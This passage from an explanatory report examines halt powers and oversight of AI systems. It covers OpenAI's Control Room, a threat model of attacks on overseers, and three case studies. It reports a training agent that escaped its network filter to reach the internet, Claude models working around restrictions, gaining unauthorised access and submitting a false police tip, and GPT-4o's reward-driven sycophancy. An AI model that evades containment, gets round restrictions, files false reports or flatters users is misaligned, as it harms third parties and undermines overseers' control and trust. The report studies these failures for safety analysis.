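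Deleting a model takes away what a company gained by breaking the law, but it is a poor way to correct errors because it removes the model's right answers along with the wrong ones. The benefits agency would do better with a recall, which keeps the system and requires the provider to fix it for everyone.

### Halt powers inside AI companies

The people who can stop a model fastest work for the company that runs it. OpenAI described its arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company distinguishes three stages. In research, models train and work in isolated environments. In internal deployment, employees use the models for real work, and the models can access the internet, internal messages and source code. In external deployment, the company releases them to customers.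 Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them. Since 2024 the committee has had the authority to delay a release, as Peters reported at the time for The Verge. On paper this gives it more power than the testers who could only object to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but the company still writes the standard and runs the review.

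OpenAI describes its central halt system for research in *Control Room*. Every research job that runs a model connects to this system. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of a job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and blocks the request if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs, so they can't forget to. If Control Room itself breaks down, frontier models in research stop producing output.

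An incident seven weeks before OpenAI described the system shows why the company wanted it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in its network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

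Stopping the job in 35 seconds would have shortened only part of this delay, because that time is counted from when a person or a monitor decides to stop it. If staff spend two hours working out whether an alert is serious, a faster switch saves almost no time. Control Room helps most when the company has decided in advance which alerts stop a job without discussion. OpenAI has done this for research models that reach the internet, and their jobs now stop automatically.

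OpenAI also halted work more broadly. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and said it would not resume training the model involved. After agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had paused research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

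None of this lets a customer shut down a model. Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the models it serves to the public. But an agency that rents a model through a vendor can stop sending claims to it, which is usually enough.

Stan describes two bills in the US Congress that would write such powers into law. The House bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order that a dangerous system be slowed down or shut down, while the Senate bill would leave that power with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked the Senate bill in September 2026. Experts doubt that a single off switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to survive the failure of any single part, and the developer may not control them all. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can't switch off other people's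 copies.

### Mistaken stops, attackers and lost service

Anyone who can stop a system can also do harm by stopping it. The agency's model makes about 500 decisions each working day, ten of them wrong. A one-day halt prevents ten wrong decisions and delays 490 right ones, many of them about payments that people need for rent. If each of the 50 caseworkers could halt the whole system, and each did so by mistake once in five years, the agency would have ten needless one-day halts a year, which would delay 5,000 decisions.

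A halt by a large supplier affects many more people. OpenAI reported that on 11 December 2024 all its services slowed down badly or failed for over four hours after a change meant to improve reliability. The outage was accidental, but it affected customers without an alternative just as a deliberate shutdown would have. Governments can cause longer interruptions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. Businesses that had built on these models lost access through no fault of their own and had no say in the decision.

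Overseers also become targets. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, several of whom work for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treat oversight as an IT system with its own weak points. They draw a map of who sends what to whom, mark every place where somebody gains the right to intervene, and go through six standard kinds of attack. At the benefits agency these might look as follows:

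- **Spoofing.** A forged message in the director's name orders a halt on the day before payments go out.
- **Tampering.** Someone changes the error figures on the dashboard, so that the overseer stops a healthy system or leaves a faulty one running.
- **Repudiation.** An overseer denies having lifted a safeguard, and no record shows who did.
- **Information disclosure.** Fraudsters learn which claims the monitor flags and adapt theirs.
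- **Denial of service.** Thousands of fake complaints bury the real ones.
- **Elevation of privilege.** A caseworker's stolen password opens settings that only the vendor should change.

Ditz and colleagues add threats that cybersecurity research usually neglects, such as bribery, coercion and disgruntled employees. These threats undermine the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, because a threatened overseer loses self-control and a bribed one no longer has fitting intentions. Ditz and colleagues also warn that a capable AI agent compromised by attackers could try to evade its overseers. They list possible threats systematically but don't measure how often they occur.

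Control Room stops all output when its control system breaks down. This is the right default for an experimental model that might escape, but it also lets anyone who can disable the control system stop all frontier research. For a device that delivers insulin, stopping could be more dangerous than continuing to run without the control system.

Commercial pressure makes people reluctant to use the powers they have. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's tighter controls add 20% to computing costs during development and are likely to make customers wait longer for new releases. In *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Axios notes that market pressure will influence how long such pauses last. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the company's August pause as a positive sign. For her, the test is whether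 laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is an argument for giving some of the power to a regulator.

### Two-person rules, graded powers and fallbacks

Most of these dangers come from giving one person a large power with no limits on its use, and an organisation can limit the power without removing it. The AI Act already has a two-person rule in Article 14(5), which bars a deployer from acting on a remote biometric identification match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

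A two-person rule for stopping a system reduces mistaken halts but also prevents some necessary ones. Suppose one caseworker acting alone would halt the system by mistake ten times a year, and a second would reject nine of those halts. The rule then leaves one mistaken halt a year. But if each caseworker independently recognises a real emergency 80% of the time, both will agree to stop in only 64% of emergencies. The rule also protects against bribery and stolen passwords, as long as the two people don't share a manager or a computer.

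Graded powers avoid much of this loss. The agency could let one person act alone when the effect is small or short, and require a second person for anything larger:

| Action | Who can start it | When a second person must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one decision | Any caseworker | Never; a reviewer decides the claim |
| Send one type of claim to staff | Any team leader | After one working day |
| Hold all refusals | The duty manager | After four hours |
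| Stop the system | The director or a deputy | Before the stop, unless people are in immediate danger |
| Restart after a stop | Someone who didn't order the stop | Always, after seeing evidence that the fault is gone |

With this arrangement, a caseworker who notices the doubled payments can get two-page payslips taken out of the system within the hour by persuading one team leader. If the caseworker is wrong, staff have a day of extra work. Time limits also keep a temporary measure from becoming permanent if nobody remembers to end it.

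If the agency halts the model, it still needs a way to decide claims. Deciding all 10,000 by hand would take 5,000 hours a month at half an hour each, or about 33 full-time staff, whom the agency probably let go when it bought the model. It could instead halt only the refusals. If the model refuses 3,000 claims a month, staff could check them all in 1,500 hours and let the approvals through. The 80 monthly overpayments would continue, but the people whom a wrong decision hurts most would be protected.

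The "safe state" in Article 14 therefore has to differ from system to system, and the agency should define it before a stop is needed. A factory robot may only need to stand still. For a benefits system, a safe state might mean that the agency continues existing payments, holds new refusals, and handles claims from people without other income first. The agency could keep the previous version of the model ready to run, and the vendor could keep a second language model under contract. If caseworkers decided some claims without the system every month, they would also still know how to do it when the system stops.

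An untested fallback may fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did. On 18 September 2026, California's governor signed an executive order that, according to Stan, asks state staff to work towards a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models and to test it regularly. The agency could test its own halt each quarter by holding all refusals for two hours on a quiet morning and timing how long it takes until no more go out.

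## Three failures followed from detection to correction

The benefits agency is hypothetical, and real failures are less tidy. Anthropic took more than two months to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police. OpenAI released an update that some of its testers had doubts about. Waymo's driverless cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it.

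### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. No customer was involved. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages described the murder and had a form for witnesses. The model filled in the form as if it had seen someone near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch.

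The tip never reached a detective because the site's records marked it as spam. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police haven't explained why it was marked that way, so outsiders can't tell whether the next false tip would be stopped too. If detectives had received this tip, they might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or for an innocent person who matched the description.

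Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days. It told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

#### Why it took 72 days

Both organisations had a record of the tip all along. Anthropic could later quote its text and the model's instructions, and the police found it in their files once they knew to look. But the police had no reason to suspect that an AI had written it, and nobody at Anthropic had yet read that part of the record. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company found the tip during a review of its models' activity that began in July. Reviewing past sessions always delays detection by at least the length of the backlog.

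Reading a random sample of sessions sooner would probably not have helped, because reviewers who read 1% of sessions have a 99% chance of missing any particular one. A program that lists every form a model submits to an outside website would detect this kind of failure better. It doesn't depend on which sessions are sampled, and nobody has to know in advance what a bad submission looks like, though somebody would still have to read the list.

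#### Who decided that it was wrong

Anthropic itself judged whether its model had acted wrongly. ABC News reports that the company's instructions had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal details or sending anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Read literally, they may have allowed the tip, unless a false witness statement counts as destructive. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic nevertheless treats submitting a sensitive form on a real website as something Claude should not have done. That is surely right, but it means the instructions were partly at fault. A list of forbidden actions works only if its author anticipates every action that should be on it. It would have been safer to let the model read pages and have the surrounding software block it from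 sending anything.

The report also describes three other kinds of incident, such as Claude getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that every case it found had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders would find this hard to check because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request. The Philadelphia case is an exception because the police confirmed what had happened. The tip probably fell outside the incident reporting laws, which mostly apply only when there is death, injury or comparable harm.

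#### What Anthropic changed

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Сизов, the cutoff covers all internal evaluations until the company is confident that it can control its agents. Anthropic also notified the White House and each government agency involved, and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

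The cut-off, a restriction of use, takes effect at once and doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but it covers only evaluations. Customers' agents still need live websites, so for them the remedy is the change in training, and it isn't clear that this will prevent another false tip. Anthropic described most of the incidents as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In Philadelphia there seems to have been no restriction to work around, so a model that learns to stop at restrictions could still send a false tip through an open form.

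Checking the repair will also be harder without live access. Anthropic can test the model on copies of websites, but good behaviour on a copy is weaker evidence than good behaviour on the real site.

Anthropic could have made the general cut-off earlier. On 30 July it had reported on incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. ABC News describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic considers those incidents much more serious than the later ones. A cut-off then would have come too late for the tip, but it would have protected outsiders for the next ten weeks.

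Philadelphia police officials have met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026). The department has publicly demanded stronger safeguards, but it has no control over the model, and before 7 October it didn't know there was a problem.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released a model even though some people had noticed beforehand that something was wrong.

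The update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised that these further behaviours could endanger people's mental health.

#### How the rewards changed the model

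OpenAI trains its chat models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One signal might rate whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. How the trained model behaves depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that an answer was bad, but users can also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and the other changes, including those to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

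Changes that pass separate tests can favor flattery when combined. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal rates the frank answer 0.3 points higher, but two new signals each rate the flattering answer 0.5 points higher.

| Weights in training | Lead of the frank answer |
|---|---|
| Main signal 100% | 0.30 |
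| Main signal 80%, first new signal 20% | 0.14 |
| Main signal 80%, second new signal 20% | 0.14 |
| Main signal 60%, both new signals 20% each | −0.02 |

An engineer who tested each new signal separately would see the frank answer score higher each time, but training with both signals rewards the flattering answer.

#### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and personality, safety tests, and an *A/B test*, in which the company gave a small share of users the new model and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks".

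The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

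The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things, and the new reward had trained the model to earn such votes. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to pass. The testers' impressions were the only evidence about the model's behaviour that didn't depend on a score, but OpenAI gave them less weight than the user data, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

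Hindsight probably makes the testers look better than they were. If they feel uneasy about every second update, their unease is weak evidence of a problem with any particular one, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they had raised doubts about harmless updates. But the company could easily have found out more by holding the update for a week and asking the testers to work out what was bothering them.

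#### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It then watched usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The correction was fast, and it worked because OpenAI had kept the old model and controlled every copy in use. The company did not need a new model or a full explanation of the cause. The rollback did not help people who had already acted on bad advice, and OpenAI's account describes no attempt to find them. Finding them would have been difficult, since the company would have had to decide which of a vast number of conversations had done harm.

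#### What OpenAI promised, and how it has held

On 2 May OpenAI announced changes to its release process. The most important change was to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It had barely announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It said that in future it would explain even small updates and their known limitations.

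OpenAI has kept at least its promise to test for sycophancy. Its system card for GPT-5, a safety document from August 2025, gives the new main model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). According to the same document, the company also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This is a sensible fix, but it could bring back the old weakness, because if the test rates answers much as training did, a model can pass by learning what scores well.

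The promise to block releases is harder to check from outside, because the public sees the updates a company releases but usually not the objections it overruled. The goblin metaphors that later spread through OpenAI's models show that a reward could still change a model's style without the company noticing. But they were mostly harmless, and they don't show what happens when testers object and the numbers look good, as in April 2025. To show that the new rule works, OpenAI could publish how often testers object, how often it releases the model anyway, and what users experience afterwards.

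### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus turns on its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo gave its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, published a preliminary account of one later incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

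| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a software version with the fault, and deploys it widely in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on, the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release an urgent update |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
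| 20 November | The Austin school district asks Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars in Austin pass stopped school buses again |
| 3 March 2026 | The NTSB publishes its preliminary account |

#### The fault and the update

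Waymo's software had long had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August version changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the road. As with GPT-4o, the failure came from combining parts that had not caused it separately.

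Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring of cars on the road. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent, identified the cause and wrote a fix. The company doesn't say which day they found the cause, so it could have been before or after NHTSA opened its evaluation on 17 October.

The first repaired cars were on the road 44 days after the first known case, and the last after 56 days. Waymo knows of 12 police citations connected with the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The recall came after the repair and changed nothing in the cars, and because Waymo owns all of them, there were no outside owners to notify. The recall did create a public record of the cause, the dates and the remedy, which is more than companies usually disclose when they fix their software.

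#### The district's cameras

School buses in the Austin Independent School District have stop-arm cameras that record vehicles failing to stop. The district could therefore count illegal passes without relying on Waymo to detect them or to decide what counted as a failure.

In its letter of 20 November, the district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five were in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates. The company was still installing the repair until 17 November, so some of the cars may have been running the old version, and the five passes don't prove that the repair had failed.

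The incident of 12 January is much better evidence, because by then every affected car had the update. At 7:55 a.m., an unoccupied Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then passed the bus. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance service a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth vehicle passed. An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. One more vehicle followed, and there was no crash.

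The November update may have worked as Waymo intended in this case. It was meant to keep a car from moving off to clear the road, and this car stayed where it was until a person gave it the wrong answer. A test of the original fault could therefore have shown complete success while cars continued to pass school buses for another reason. The outcome that matters is whether the car waits until the bus has finished loading, and a test of that would have had to include the remote staff.

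In its account, the NTSB doesn't explain why the employee answered "No". The car depended on one person's answer, and a wrong "No" was much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", which would only have kept the car waiting. Waymo could let one employee tell a car to stay put but require two to agree before the car passes a suspected school bus. If each wrongly answered "No" once in 200 times, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong once in 40,000 times. The benefit would be smaller if both were looking at the same unclear picture.

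#### Whether to stop driving at school hours

The district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined. The district had the best independent evidence of the failures but no authority to order a halt.

Waymo argued that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that they had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo also said that none of the school-bus incidents had led to a collision, and that the cars' sensors for detecting people had kept working throughout.

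The overall crash record is a serious argument against taking the cars off the road altogether. If passengers had switched to human drivers, there would have been more human drivers around school buses, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. But the crash record is an average over all driving, so it doesn't show how the cars behave around stopped school buses, where Waymo knew they had a fault. The relevant comparison is between the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass and the share that human drivers pass. Waymo's Safety Board looked at the human rate before it decided on the recall, but the NHTSA filing gives neither rate.

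The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the risk was low. Waymo's filing mentions at least 13 cases, the first one and the 12 that led to citations. With no collisions in 13 cases, the chance of a collision in each could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The real risk is almost certainly far lower, since the cars could still detect children and brake for them, but 13 cases are too few to show it.

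On balance, the district's argument for a temporary halt was stronger than the case against it. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools for a few hours a day, which would have worked whatever the cause of the illegal passes. If the halt had still been in place on the morning of 12 January, the car would probably not have been near that bus. Waymo could have ended the halt after a set number of school-bus encounters without an illegal pass, with the district's cameras as a check.

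#### What the two agencies have found

Neither agency had reached a conclusion about the cause in these documents. In March 2026 the NTSB was still investigating the incident of 12 January and similar ones in Austin, including one two days later with a bus on a special-needs route. It intends to determine the probable cause and issue safety recommendations, which Waymo would not be legally required to follow. The explanation in NHTSA's recall file comes from Waymo, not the regulator, and covers only the fault that Waymo repaired in November, not the remote employee's mistake in January.

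### The three cases compared

| | False police tip | GPT-4o update | School buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Anthropic, in a review of past activity | Some testers before release; OpenAI, from usage and feedback, afterwards | Waymo's monitoring and the district's bus cameras |
| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI's management, against the testers' doubts | Waymo's safety committees |
| What changed | No live internet in internal evaluations; changes to training | New system prompt, then the old model | Software update, then a recall |
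| From first failure to first remedy | At most 83 days | About 3 days | 44 days |
| Where the loop broke | Detection | The decision to release | The check that the correction was enough |

The last row of the table simplifies what went wrong. Anthropic's instructions were also at fault, and OpenAI had no test that could detect sycophancy. Waymo's oversight loop failed partly because the people who wanted a halt couldn't order one.

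The three cases appear here because each illustrates a different kind of break, so they can't show how often each kind occurs. They also can't show that OpenAI oversees its models better than Anthropic does because it reacted in three days. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and could see its flattery, while the false tip was a single message that looked as if a person had sent it.

All three failures also became public, mostly through the companies' own reports. Companies can't report failures they never discover, so 72 days may be quick compared with cases nobody knows about. The companies' explanations of the causes are plausible, but the companies chose what to disclose, and outsiders have been able to check only parts of the explanations, such as the tip in the police records and the videos from the buses.

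The repair times are a poor guide for an organisation like the benefits agency, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Waymo each built the system they ran and did not have to persuade a vendor to fix it.
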